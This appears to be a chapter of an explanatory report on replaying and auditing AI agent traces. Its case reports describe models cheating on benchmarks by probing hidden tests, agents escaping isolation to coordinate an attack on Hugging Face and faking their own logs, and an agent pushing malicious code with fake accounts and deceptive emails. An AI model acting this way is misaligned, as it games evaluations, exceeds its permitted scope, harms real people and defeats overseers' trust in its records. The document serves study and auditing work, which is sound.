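The name of a replay mode doesn't always describe what it does. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a recorder with five replay modes, three of which don't run anything. Its "exact" mode only reports whether a run meets two conditions for exact repetition: a fixed software environment and a seed on every model call.

### Calls that the record does not contain

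Suppose the developer replays the wrong-Dana run with a different model and takes the tool outputs from the record. The new model selects the right customer and requests the orders of C-2877. The record contains only the orders of C-1041, so there is no recorded output to return for this call.

*Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) sets out a protocol for such experiments. The experimenter first states what stays fixed, including the model, the prompt, the tool definitions, the stopping rule and the state of the environment. Besides a stored list of tool responses, the experimenter needs an explicit rule for calls that match none of them, because the agent may make different calls during the replay. If the tools can change a simulated environment, the experimenter resets it before each attempt. The experimenter also records each attempt separately, so that a successful retry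 can't hide an earlier failure.

The protocol does not prescribe a rule for unmatched calls. For the call about C-2877, the developer could choose among these:

- Stop the replay and report the step. SymTrace does this. It compares the position and content of each early call with the record, and ends the replay if they don't match.
- Send the call to a copy of the shop's database as it stood during the original run. The replay can then continue, but the developer needs such a copy.
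- Return an error. The agent may then react to a problem that the real shop would not have caused.
- Return the closest recorded answer. The agent would ask about the Bristol customer and receive the Leeds customer's orders.

The last two put false information into the agent's history, so the agent's later actions are weak evidence of what it would have done in the shop.

Unmatched calls are especially common after a change of model. *The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) tested this with two Qwen3 models that repaired software, with 4 billion and 14 billion parameters. Gonuguntla went back to a point 30% or 70% of the way through each recorded run, rebuilt the environment by repeating the recorded commands, and let either the same model or the other one continue. The table gives the average share of the remaining recorded steps that came before the new run first differed from the recording.

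| Recorded model → continuing model | From 30% | From 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Small → small | 27% | 63% |
| Small → large | 3% | 34% |
| Large → large | 74% | 86% |
| Large → small | 8% | 39% |

The single-model rows show how much would have changed without a switch, even at temperature 0. After an early switch to the other model, at least 92% of the remaining record no longer applied. Rebuilding the environment is unlikely to explain this, because 99.99% of the repeated commands returned the same exit code as before.

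Gonuguntla also tried to use the second model's own recorded run on the same task to predict the result of a switch. The prediction was wrong in all five cases where either it or the real result was a success. Five cases are few, and the models solved at most 3% of the tasks on their own. But the steps differ enough to show that a developer can't judge a cheaper model by looking up its answers in another model's traces.

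### Testing a fix with Chronicle

If the developer changes only a tool's code, a replay can reuse more of the recorded run. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) turns recorded failures into automatic tests of such changes.

The program Chronicle records a run at its boundaries, the points where the agent calls the model, calls a tool or chooses which part of the program runs next. The developer marks each boundary with a line of code. Each time the run crosses one, Chronicle saves the input, the output and details such as the model version. It numbers the crossings, so three model calls become agent[1], agent[2] and agent[3].

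In a cut-point replay, the developer lists the crossings that should run live with new code, and Chronicle uses the recorded results for the rest. For the wrong-Dana run, the developer could keep the model's recorded choices and run only the refund tool, with its new city check, in a test environment. The test passes if the tool rejects the payment.

Chronicle replays the outputs recorded at each boundary in order, so the third call at a boundary gets the third output recorded there. If the new code makes more or fewer calls than the record contains, the replay stops with an error. This check covers the number of calls but not their order. For example, if the original run looked up the Leeds customer's orders before the Bristol customer's, and the new code reverses the two lookups, the replay continues and returns each customer's orders for the other. Chawla and Koul acknowledge this problem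 and suggest adding a checksum that depends on the order, but the version they tested does not have one. The check also misses any call that the developer forgot to mark, which runs live.

They tested Chronicle on six recorded failures of small agents they had built. Each agent made a model call, a tool call and a second model call. In one failure, the refund amount equaled the order number. In another, an agent asked to sell about $1,000 worth of shares sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000.

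The tests replayed the first model call from the record and ran the rest live. In all six cases, the test failed with the faulty tool, passed once the tool had a guard, and still passed after a harmless edit. A test that replayed everything failed on all three versions, because the tool never ran and the test reused the recorded unsafe result each time.

Full replay gave identical results in 20 repetitions and made no model calls. However, all six agents used simulated models with fixed answers, so even live reruns should have been identical. The result shows that recording and playback work, but not how well Chronicle's live parts would perform with a real model.

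Chawla and Koul also made 192 small changes to the guarded tools, such as replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". The tests caught 51. None of the other 141 let the recorded unsafe action through, but 110 of them didn't change how the tools handled the single recorded input, so no test based on that input could have caught them. For example, if the recorded refund was £5,000, the test can't detect that someone has raised the limit from £100 to £1,000. A recorded failure is a good test of whether that exact failure can happen again, but it tests little else about the guard.

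### Going back to an earlier step

Developers can also use replay during a run. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets a stuck agent return to an earlier step and try again, with a note about what went wrong.

AgentRewind, their program, writes one record for each model call and each tool call. It also saves the agent's working folder at every call, using the version-control software Git, so that each record identifies the files before and after. When the agent goes back, AgentRewind does the following:

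1. It restores the files from the snapshot.
2. It restores the earlier conversation from the log, without calling the model or the tools again.
3. It adds the agent's note to the conversation.
4. It makes a new model call, and the run continues live.

Gonuguntla's method repeats the recorded commands, which is safe if they affect only a disposable copy of the environment. AgentRewind doesn't repeat them, so any request an earlier step sent to an outside service is sent only once. But it can't undo such a request, for example a refund to the wrong customer.

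The researchers tested AgentRewind on MettleBench, a set of 82 engineering tasks with hidden checklists. After each submission, the agent learned which requirement it had failed first. If this was the same requirement five times in a row, the run ended in failure.

| What the agent did after a failed submission | Tasks solved, GPT-5.4 | Tasks solved, GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Continued from where it was | 62.2% | 33.7% |
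| Continued, with a safety model reviewing each action | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| Started again with notes on earlier attempts | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Used AgentRewind | 87.8% | 51.2% |

For the smaller model, the gain over starting again was not statistically significant. MettleBench probably also favours AgentRewind, because many of the benchmark's tasks involve operations that are hard to undo, such as overwriting a source file. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, AgentRewind raised success from 78.7% to 83.1%, a gain of about four tasks out of 89.

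In one MettleBench task, the agent had to repair a software library and catalogue some files, including six that were deliberately damaged and had to stay that way. It repaired the library in all three runs described. In the run where it continued in place, it had overwritten the damaged files and could not recreate them exactly. In the run where it started over, it got the files back but lost its repairs each time. With AgentRewind, it returned to the point just before the cataloguing, kept the repairs and completed the task.

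Restoring only part of the earlier state worked much worse. With only the conversation restored, GPT-5.4 solved 43.9% of the tasks, fewer than when it simply continued. This agrees with the grid experiment by Pakhomov and colleagues, in which models did worse after an edit that removed a mistake from the history but left it in the grid. With only the files restored, GPT-5.4 solved 65.9%.

### The AppWorld replays

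An environment can also contain hidden state, which affects later steps but doesn't appear in the trace. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (Liu and Lu, 2026) examines how hidden state affects replays in AppWorld, the simulation of everyday apps. Liu and Lu took 147 recorded runs by a 2024 version of GPT-4o and replayed the 71 that had failed. The agent had acted by writing short programs that called the apps. The replay ran the same programs in a fresh copy of AppWorld, without calling a model.

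They counted a replay as exact if it matched the original run in three ways:

- The programs printed the same text.
- They made the same changes to the databases.
- AppWorld's tests gave the same verdict, with the same numbers of tests passed and failed.

Liu and Lu replayed each run twice under each of two conditions, and both replays had to match. In the first, they used the declared settings, including a fixed seed for the random-number generator. In the second, they also reset the generator to that seed before every interaction.

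| What had to match | Declared settings | Generator reset each time |
|---|---|---|
| Printed text, database changes and verdict | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
| Database changes and verdict | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| Verdict only | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

One run took too long to finish under either condition, so its final state is unknown.

Most of the gap between 42 and 68 exact replays comes from logins. An AppWorld login returns a token, a piece of text that identifies the user in later calls, with a randomly chosen expiry time. Under the declared settings, the expiry times in 25 replays differed from those in the record. When Liu and Lu ran the rest of the recorded programs anyway, 24 of the 25 ended with the right database changes and verdict. Of the 30 runs with at least two login requests, only 1 replayed exactly under the declared settings, compared with 27 when the generator was reset.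 The other 41 runs replayed exactly under both conditions.

The different expiry times did no harm here because the recorded programs did the same thing regardless. A live model that took over from that point would read different text and might act differently. A developer who plans to continue a run with a live model therefore has reason to use the stricter comparison.

Another four replays printed the right text and got the right verdict but left different data in the phone app's database, including different password-reset codes. Comparing verdicts alone would have missed the difference.

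### The same response with different rows

Replays that match in all three ways can still differ. In one run with 20 logins, the replays under both conditions passed every check and ended with identical database tables. But the random-number generators had reached different positions in their sequences, and the programs held different login tokens in memory.

Liu and Lu then added one call to each replay that made the simulated Spotify app send a password-reset code to a given email address. Both calls had the same arguments and returned the same success response. But they wrote different rows to the Spotify and Gmail databases, because the app generated a different code in each replay. When the researchers set both generators to the same position just before the call and left the tokens as they were, the rows also matched. They got both results in each of two repetitions.

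Each code is valid in its own run, so the difference may never matter. But if the next recorded step entered the code from the original run, the app would reject it.

A second test on the same run also gave different responses. The last login had produced a different token from the first under the declared settings, but the same token when the generator was reset each time. Liu and Lu added a program that logged out with the latest token and then used the first one to change playlist data. The app accepted the change under the declared settings but rejected it with the resets, because the logout had cancelled that token. Comparing the databases beforehand could not have revealed the problem, because AppWorld keeps its list of cancelled tokens outside them and the latest token was in the program's memory.

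The researchers designed both additions to expose such differences and tried them on a single run. The results show that hidden state can change what a later step does, but not how often this happens in ordinary work. Liu and Lu found no differences in 12 runs from another benchmark, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, though most of the calls there involved files.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp had the same problem with the random-number generator. Their restored copies of an environment differed from the live run until they also saved the generator's position, after which all 24 restored states matched. They found another piece of hidden state in AppWorld. Copying saved database files back into place had no effect because AppWorld kept using a version in memory, and no error appeared. They discovered this only because they compared the restored state with the saved one.

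### What a successful replay means

A developer could correctly report that 42, 66, 68 or 70 of the 71 AppWorld runs replayed, depending on what they held fixed during the replay and what they compared. Saying that a run replayed is therefore meaningful only if the developer states both.

The number of exact replays also depends on when the database changes are saved. Liu and Lu saved them before AppWorld's tests ran. Exporting them afterwards, as is usual, would have reduced the number of exact replays from 42 to 35 under the declared settings, and from 68 to 58 with the resets. The tests could redirect the export to a different database, so some correct replays would have appeared to fail.

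Khatchadourian lists five levels at which two runs can be compared:

| What is compared | Example of a difference it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Final decision | The agent refunds the lamp in one run and refuses in the other |
| Set of tools | Only one run looks up the items in the order |
| Order of tools | One run repeats a search |
| Tools and arguments | The same lookup concerns a different customer |
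| Tools, arguments and results | The same lookup returns a different price |

In one of Khatchadourian's experiments, Claude Sonnet 4 handled 50 invented data problems three times each. The decision was the same in all three runs in 84% of cases, but the order of tool calls was the same in only 26%. In a case with a negative share price, the recorded decision was always to quarantine the data, but only one of the three runs called the tool that alerts a human. Some of the agreement on decisions may be artificial, because the program recorded "quarantine" whenever it couldn't find a decision in the model's answer.

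The number of repetitions also affects the result. If an agent gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, three runs all agree with probability 0.9³ + 0.1³, or 73%, while eight runs all agree only 43% of the time. So the 20 identical replays in the Chronicle test are not comparable with the two per condition in the AppWorld study. The two studies also compared different things.

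### Payments, emails and storage

Before a partial replay of the refund run, the developer has to decide which tools may run again. The three that only read data are safe to repeat. Reusing the recorded outputs of the payment and email tools avoids a second refund or confirmation, but then the developer can't tell whether the payment provider would accept a changed request. Chawla and Koul recommend a sandbox, an isolated test environment, for any tool that can do damage. However, a sandbox may accept a refund that the provider's real fraud checks would block. Similarly, a test mailbox can show what the agent wrote and to whom, but not how the customer would reply.

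Recordings of short runs take up little storage. Chronicle used at most 1.44 kilobytes per crossing in its tests, and at that rate the 11 model and tool calls of the refund run would take about 16 kilobytes. Longer runs can need far more, because the input to each model call contains the history so far. If every step adds 2 kilobytes to the history, the full inputs of 100 model calls take about 10 megabytes, although the final history is only 200 kilobytes. A recorder can save most of this space by storing each piece of text once. Snapshots of the files add to the total, but Git stores unchanged files only once, and AgentRewind leaves out caches and build folders.

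Recordings also contain names, addresses and other personal data. Chronicle removes sensitive values before it saves anything, which protects customers but limits what developers can check in a later replay. If it removes the email addresses from the refund run, a developer can't see whether the confirmation went to Leeds or Bristol.

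## Case reports: what investigators learned from traces

When investigators can't replay a run, they have to work from the record. In three cases from the summer of 2026, reading the traces changed how investigators understood a benchmark score, an attack by hundreds of agents, and a security alert.

### A task length of 11, 71 or 270 hours

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, summarises how well a model handles long tasks as its 50% time horizon. This is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It doesn't measure how long the model can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out. In June 2026, METR (2026) used its usual set of software tasks to try to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

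Some of the runs involved cheating, by which METR means that a model improves its score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol used code hidden in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. A list of passes and fails would not show either method.

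METR had access to the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes as it works. METR's post gives the definition and these examples, but not how METR found cheating or the share of runs affected. On frequency, METR reports only that it detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness.

The estimate depends on how METR counts those runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
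|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The rule for counting cheating can change a model's measured horizon. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 20 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. If cheating counts as failure, it succeeds 30% of the time, so its horizon is shorter than 20 hours. If cheating counts as success, it succeeds 70% of the time, so its horizon is longer. Excluding the cheating runs leaves three successes in six, which puts the horizon at about 20 hours.

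Both ways of scoring cheating runs make an assumption that the traces can't confirm. Counting them as failures assumes the model couldn't solve the task honestly, though it may have found a shortcut first. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving the runs out avoids both assumptions, but it left METR without data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about the horizon. Rerunning the tasks with the loopholes closed would better test what the model can do.

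If the reviewers missed any cheating, those runs still count as successes under the standard rule, which would make the 11.3-hour figure too high. METR also thinks the prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats.

For these reasons, METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Choosing a different figure would have changed the model's ranking. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. The trace review showed that the score was unreliable but could not supply a better one, so METR used other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It judged from these that Sol was not significantly ahead of the best existing models.

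OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post before publication. METR says this review did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to use one specified vulnerability to get a piece of data, called a flag, from a target program. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but many found a way to exchange messages.

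OpenAI invited two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine the records at its offices for a total of six days. The results are in the report by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They had two main sources:

- A copy of the agents' main message board, with 1.2 million entries. Agents had split long files across many entries, and the investigators pieced these together into over 70,000 messages and files.
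- About 1,300 transcripts, each with the actions and raw reasoning of one agent. Many were millions of tokens long.

On the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. Such a selection can show what attackers did but not what share of agents took part. For the third visit, OpenAI searched for every agent that had used the main board during the study period. This search returned 1,196 transcripts, including some from the first set.

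Nobody could read all the transcripts in six days, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol agents search them, sort the messages into categories and pick out passages for people to check. The investigators also traced messages to the runs that wrote and read them, which let them follow an idea from one agent to another.

Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. They concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and much less to find answers. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended and were looking for another way to get a passing score. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the flags. But after reading the ExploitGym paper, they believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way.

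OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags they already had and received full marks. The investigators could see this only by comparing the agents' reasoning with how OpenAI had set up the test.

Much of the later work followed from the false belief, so it may have been the decisive error. Testing that would require restarting the agents with the correct information. The investigators couldn't do this with the unreleased research model that made up about 95% of the attackers, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

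### Gaps and errors in the Hugging Face record

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. Wijk and colleagues reconstructed the missing times and checked their method against 20 tool calls for which OpenAI retrieved exact times. The order of the main stages is fairly certain, though the order of two messages sent a minute apart would be much less so. The board began late on 8 July, most of its users turned to Hugging Face on 11 July, and a large group of agents stopped together early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators don't know.

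To check how complete the transcripts were, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and searched for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that they had transcripts from the agents behind well over 95% of the activity on the board. But many transcripts had gaps, so they estimated that the transcripts recorded only a bit over 90% of that activity. Agents had also used other channels, which the copy of the main board doesn't cover.

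Some of the agents had altered their own records. In one transcript, an agent runs a command that should print the word "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST" because the agent had arranged for a different command to run in its place. An automatic search found clear evidence of such substitutions in 96 transcripts, or about 7%. All were small, obvious tests, but the investigators can't rule out better-hidden ones. The search also missed at least one known case, so 96 is probably too low.

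The estimated share of agents interested in tampering with their transcripts depends on what the searching model counted. At least 20% showed clear interest, but earlier searches with looser criteria gave a figure of around 50%.

The AI readers made mistakes that took the investigators some time to notice. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. When an agent submitted harmful code under an innocent label, one reader described this without making clear that it was malicious and deceptive. Sol was also one of the models under investigation, and the investigators say they might not have noticed if it had misled them.

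People misread the records too. The investigators first took "PHASEONE" in the messages for a stage of a project, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. The agent that usually used this name was one of the main organisers. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work from it, directly or through others.

METR and Redwood published a joint report on the incident, and OpenAI wrote its own, partly informed by the joint investigation. Agreement between the two reports is therefore not fully independent confirmation. Wijk and colleagues, who wrote the joint report, did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the joint report and limited it to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where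 they note otherwise.

The accounts also cover different periods. The joint investigation covers events only up to 13 July. In a conference talk, OpenAI described agents using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and a compromise of its own systems that continued after 13 July. The joint report also dates the start of the ExploitGym experiments to 7 July in one place and 8 July in another, although the earliest transcript begins on the evening of 7 July.

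In September, Fortune (2026) reported that researchers had found agent activity on other websites, including a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher. Agents had made close to 30 edits there between May and July, leaving links to help each other with tasks.

### Nineteen actions in 122 runs

On 28 July 2026, security staff at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. They traced it to an agent that had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes what they found in the rest of the evaluation.

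AISI had been testing seven models on two simulated computer networks, with internet access enabled and the developers' filters against cyber misuse disabled. Its staff scanned the transcripts of all 122 runs automatically, and experts analysed them by hand. The security company NSFOCUS reports in its *AI Security Incident Case* that the transcripts contain over 212,000 messages, or about 1,700 per run.

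The initial alert concerned one run. The review found unsanctioned actions in ten:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

AISI counted each distinct action that went beyond the scope of the test, so one run could contribute several. It then assessed each action's potential to cause real-world harm. A reader's comment under a post by the security writer Bruce Schneier, *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), lists seven actions for the most serious run, including researching the project's maintainers, concealing the agent's identity, and sending deceptive emails. In this list, using several fake accounts is part of one action, while two sets of hidden instructions aimed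 at other AI systems count as two. Grouping the actions differently would change the total of 19 without changing what the agent did. AISI stresses that the 19 were not separate incidents and that most came from a single sustained effort.

The traces also revealed things that outsiders could not have known from the public record. When someone warned that the proposed code was malicious, a second account defended it. The same agent controlled both accounts and had planned to delay the second comment so that it would look independent, according to the figure from AISI's technical report that Willison (2026) describes.

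It is less clear whether the agent knew it was dealing with real people, and AISI calls the evidence mixed. The project is hosted on GitHub, and in reasoning quoted in iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the agent thought it more likely that "GitHub is genuinely real". Yet it apparently concluded that the developers were part of the test. It is also uncertain whether such reasoning explains an agent's actions at all.

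The cause is also uncertain. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going beyond its scope. But some agents went beyond it even with the right instructions, so the mistake can't explain every case, though it may have made such behaviour more likely. To measure that, AISI would need to compare otherwise identical runs with and without the mistake.

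People also disagree about whether the agents broke a rule. AISI published the prompt, and Schneier concludes from it that the models found loopholes without breaking the rules. AISI acknowledges that it had not specifically told the agents to avoid misusing the internet or manipulating people. Whether the actions were "unsanctioned" therefore depends on what the testers intended, which a reader can't work out from the tool calls alone.

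AISI found no resulting real-world harm. The maintainer refused the malicious code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment. But some actions had a limited real effect. According to the figure Willison describes, the agent briefly had access to that environment.

### How often it happens elsewhere

A single trace can show that an agent is capable of a behaviour, if the record is sound. If the timestamps are also reliable, it can show which action came first. These are the main strengths of a case report. To estimate how often the behaviour occurs, investigators need to know how many runs could have shown it and what happened in the other runs.

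The Hugging Face figures give very different rates depending on which agents are counted. The roughly 700 attackers were 58% of the agents that used the board. Of the 533 agents active on the board around the time of the attack, over 90% soon joined in. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and if there were 20,000, the attackers were 3.5% of them. That isn't a rate of misconduct either, because the investigators studied only agents that had used the board, and others may have cheated on their own.

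AISI has a clearer total because its staff reviewed every run. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%, but these runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. One agent's decision could therefore add several runs to the count. The open internet access, missing filters and faulty prompts also make the result a poor guide to ordinary use. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other settings.

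Case reports are also a poor basis for estimating how common a behaviour is, because investigators usually write them after something has gone wrong. AISI, for example, looked at its runs because one of them set off an alarm. Runs that set off no alarm may contain the same behaviour, or none of it. To estimate a rate for ordinary work, researchers would have to draw runs from that work at random and review them all in the same way.

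AISI has started auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour and plans to have METR review the incident independently. Wijk and colleagues had no mandate to establish whether the Hugging Face attack was part of a wider pattern or how the behaviour arose in training. Finding a cause in training would require more than the agents' traces, and METR expects a full investigation of that kind to take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

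## What makes a trace usable as audit evidence

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack worked with transcripts that had gaps and, in about 7% of cases, outputs that agents had altered. A developer fixing a bug can often tolerate such flaws, because they can test a guess by running the agent again. An auditor has to use records kept by the company under audit, sometimes for a run that nobody can repeat, to reach a conclusion that other people will rely on.

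### The auditor's questions

For the refund of Dana Reyes's lamp, an auditor would need answers to four questions.

| Question | Data needed | In the refund run |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | Every call with its arguments and output, and the records of the systems it changed | The call to issue_refund, and the payment provider's own entry for R-907 |
| On whose authority? | The identity of the person who asked, the agent's permissions, the rules in force and any approvals | Evidence that the request came from the customer, and the version of the system prompt that allowed refunds under £50 |
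| On what information? | The source of each argument, and the model's input at each step | The order record with the price of £48.00 |
| Is the record complete and unaltered? | Independent records for comparison, and protection against later changes | The provider's list of all refunds that day |

A bare list of calls is weakest as evidence that the agent was authorized to act. It can show that the payment provider accepted a refund, but that proves only that the agent had working credentials. If a manager has to approve refunds, the log must link each approval to the exact arguments of the call it covers. An approval of £48.00 for customer C-2877 doesn't cover a payment to C-1041, even if the agent requested both in the same minute.

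### Where each argument came from

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works, describe a run as a graph with two kinds of node. Some nodes are items with content, such as documents, arguments and outputs. The others are events, such as tool calls. Of the nine relations that can connect them, three are enough to link the shop's order record to the refund:

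1. The list_items call *generates* an order record in which the lamp costs £48.00.
2. The argument "amount: 48.00" *derives* from that record.
3. The issue_refund call *uses* the argument.
4. The same call *generates* refund R-907.

Each argument in a tool call has its own chain of sources, and those sources can differ greatly in quality. An email might take its address from the shop's database and its text from a web page that anyone can edit. A rule about which tools the agent may use can't distinguish between these sources, so a check on sensitive actions has to examine each argument.

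A complete chain can still end in a wrong action. In the wrong-Dana run, the number C-1041 derives from a real search result, and every later link is sound. Wang and colleagues therefore distinguish derivation from support, where support means that the evidence justifies the claim or action. To find the mistake, the auditor has to compare the chosen customer's city with the request.

The survey also classifies links by how they are known. The program that runs the agent can record which argument a call used and which output it generated. A person or a model infers other links after the run, and some links are only declared by the agent, such as through a citation in its answer. Someone usually has to infer whether an output influenced a later choice, because an ordinary log does not record this, however detailed it is.

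Wang and colleagues advise developers to log at the level of steps and spend the rest of the budget on making runs replayable and writing clear rules for annotators. Logging every token would cost more without supplying the missing links. If a run can't be replayed, an auditor can still reconstruct it and follow its values, but can't claim that the agent would have acted differently given other information.

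It is unclear how accurately anyone can do all this at once. None of the 25 entries in the survey's benchmark catalogue tests a whole chain from evidence through tools and memory to the result. The survey team did the coding itself, without an independent second coder, and the survey doesn't claim to include every relevant work.

### Following information through a language model

Security engineers have long used taint tracking to follow untrusted data through ordinary programs. A tool labels data from outside the program and passes the label on whenever the program copies the data or calculates with it. This works because the code determines exactly which values each instruction reads.

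A language model draws on its whole context as it writes. If all output based on untrusted input were labelled untrusted, one untrusted web page would put the label on everything the model wrote afterwards, and the label would no longer distinguish anything. Searching for copied text labels too little, because it misses reworded information and implicit propagation.

NeuroTaint, the auditing program by Cai and colleagues from the first section, combines several tests. For each sensitive call, it looks for a link to earlier untrusted outputs in this order:

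1. It adds a unique code to each tool output as the agent runs, and later checks whether the code appears in the call's arguments.
2. It finds the longest sequence that the output and the argument share, and divides its length by that of the shorter text. A ratio of 0.15 counts as a link.
3. It compares the meaning of the two texts through embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's content. A similarity of 0.60 usually counts as a link.
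4. It repeats this comparison on short passages, so that one planted paragraph doesn't get lost in a long page.
5. If it still finds nothing, it has a language model judge whether the agent would have made the same call with neutral text in place of the suspect output.

An auditor can't apply the first test to an existing log, because the code had to be in the output when the agent read it. The fifth test is a prediction about a rerun, so under the reporting standard that Pakhomov and Nijkamp proposed, it would need validation against real reruns before anyone used it to claim a cause.

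NeuroTaint found 187 of the 200 links in its authors' benchmark:

| What connects the source to the action | Links | Found |
|---|---|---|
| The added code | 15 | 15 |
| Matching text | 45 | 45 |
| One passage of a long document | 15 | 15 |
| Reworded content | 85 | 75 |
| Only the decision to act | 40 | 37 |

Most of the misses involved information that had been reworded several times. The program also raised 16 false alarms in the 200 scenarios without a link, mostly where the agent's output covered the same topic as the source or contained information the model could have produced without the source. The older system FIDES raised 106, because it treats any path from an untrusted source to a sensitive tool as strong evidence.

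Half of the scenarios contained a link, which makes the 92.1% precision higher than it would be in ordinary work. If only one run in 100 contained a link and the error rates stayed the same, NeuroTaint would find about 94 of the 100 real links in 10,000 runs and raise about 792 false alarms. Only about one flag in nine would be right. Ordinary runs may produce fewer false alarms than these deliberately confusing scenarios, but an auditor should still treat a flag as a reason to check the run.

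The model that runs the agent also affects the score. The main test used GPT-4.1 mini. With Claude Opus 4.6, NeuroTaint found only 54.7% of the links, apparently in part because Opus ignored some of the planted instructions, so the information never reached the action. The benchmark counted these cases as misses because its labels describe what each scenario was meant to produce. The lower figure therefore reflects both the agent's resistance to attack and the auditor's mistakes.

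### Provenance graphs from ordinary logs

*AgentTrails* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that rebuilds a provenance graph from a finished log. The program first links a tool's output to a later call if the call's arguments contain exactly the same identifier, such as a file name or web address. It stores weaker evidence, such as a shared search term, as a candidate link.

A language model then reviews the draft and proposes edits. The program accepts an edit only if it refers to existing nodes, respects the order of events and fits the graph's structure. Exact links, candidates and the model's edits stay distinguishable, so an auditor can rely on the exact links alone. In the refund run, the order number O-5619 would give an exact link from step 2 to steps 3 and 4. A matching price would be weaker evidence, since two items can cost the same.

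AgentTrails compares several runs by grouping calls with similar tool names, inputs and outputs, and positions in the graph. Each group becomes one node in a joint graph, which also shows how many runs contain each link. Wu and colleagues demonstrated this on three runs of a gene-analysis task. The run with the highest score went directly from two datasets to the result, while the lower-scoring runs made extra calls outside that path.

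This comparison shows extra, missing or reordered steps more clearly than wrong values. The correct refund run and the wrong-Dana run use the same tools and have nearly the same links, so they would probably merge into a single path. An auditor would have to open the list_orders node to see that one run has C-2877 and the other has C-1041.

The accuracy of the graphs is still unknown. Wu and colleagues have marked 234 links in ten traces by hand but have not finished their evaluation. Any such test is also limited because several graphs of the same run can be defensible. For example, annotators may disagree about whether a document that the agent read but didn't need counts as a source.

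### Completeness and integrity

An agent that can edit its own log can remove the evidence of what it did. The harness, or a gateway between the agent and its tools, should therefore write the log to storage that the agent doesn't have the credentials to change. Writing one entry before each call and another after it also helps, because a call interrupted by a crash will still appear in the log.

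An auditor can check for missing entries by comparing the trace with records that someone else keeps. If the payment provider lists three refunds and the trace contains two, the trace is missing one. This works only for actions that leave a record elsewhere, and reading a confidential file may not. Wang and colleagues note that there is no agreed measure of how complete a trace is, since the missing part is by definition unrecorded. They suggest testing a logger in an artificial setting where a second, exhaustive record exists.

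A hash chain helps an auditor detect later changes. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. In the chain, the logger calculates the fingerprint hᵢ of each entry from that entry and the fingerprint before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ).

Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, but a toy version is easier to follow. It multiplies the previous fingerprint by 31, adds the number in the new entry, and keeps the last three digits. The chain starts from 0, and the refund is in pence.

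| Entry | Fingerprint with the true refund, £48.00 | Fingerprint with a false refund, £44.00 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Customer 2877 | 877 | 877 |
| 2. Refund of 4800 or 4400 | 987 | 587 |
| 3. Reference 907 | 504 | 104 |

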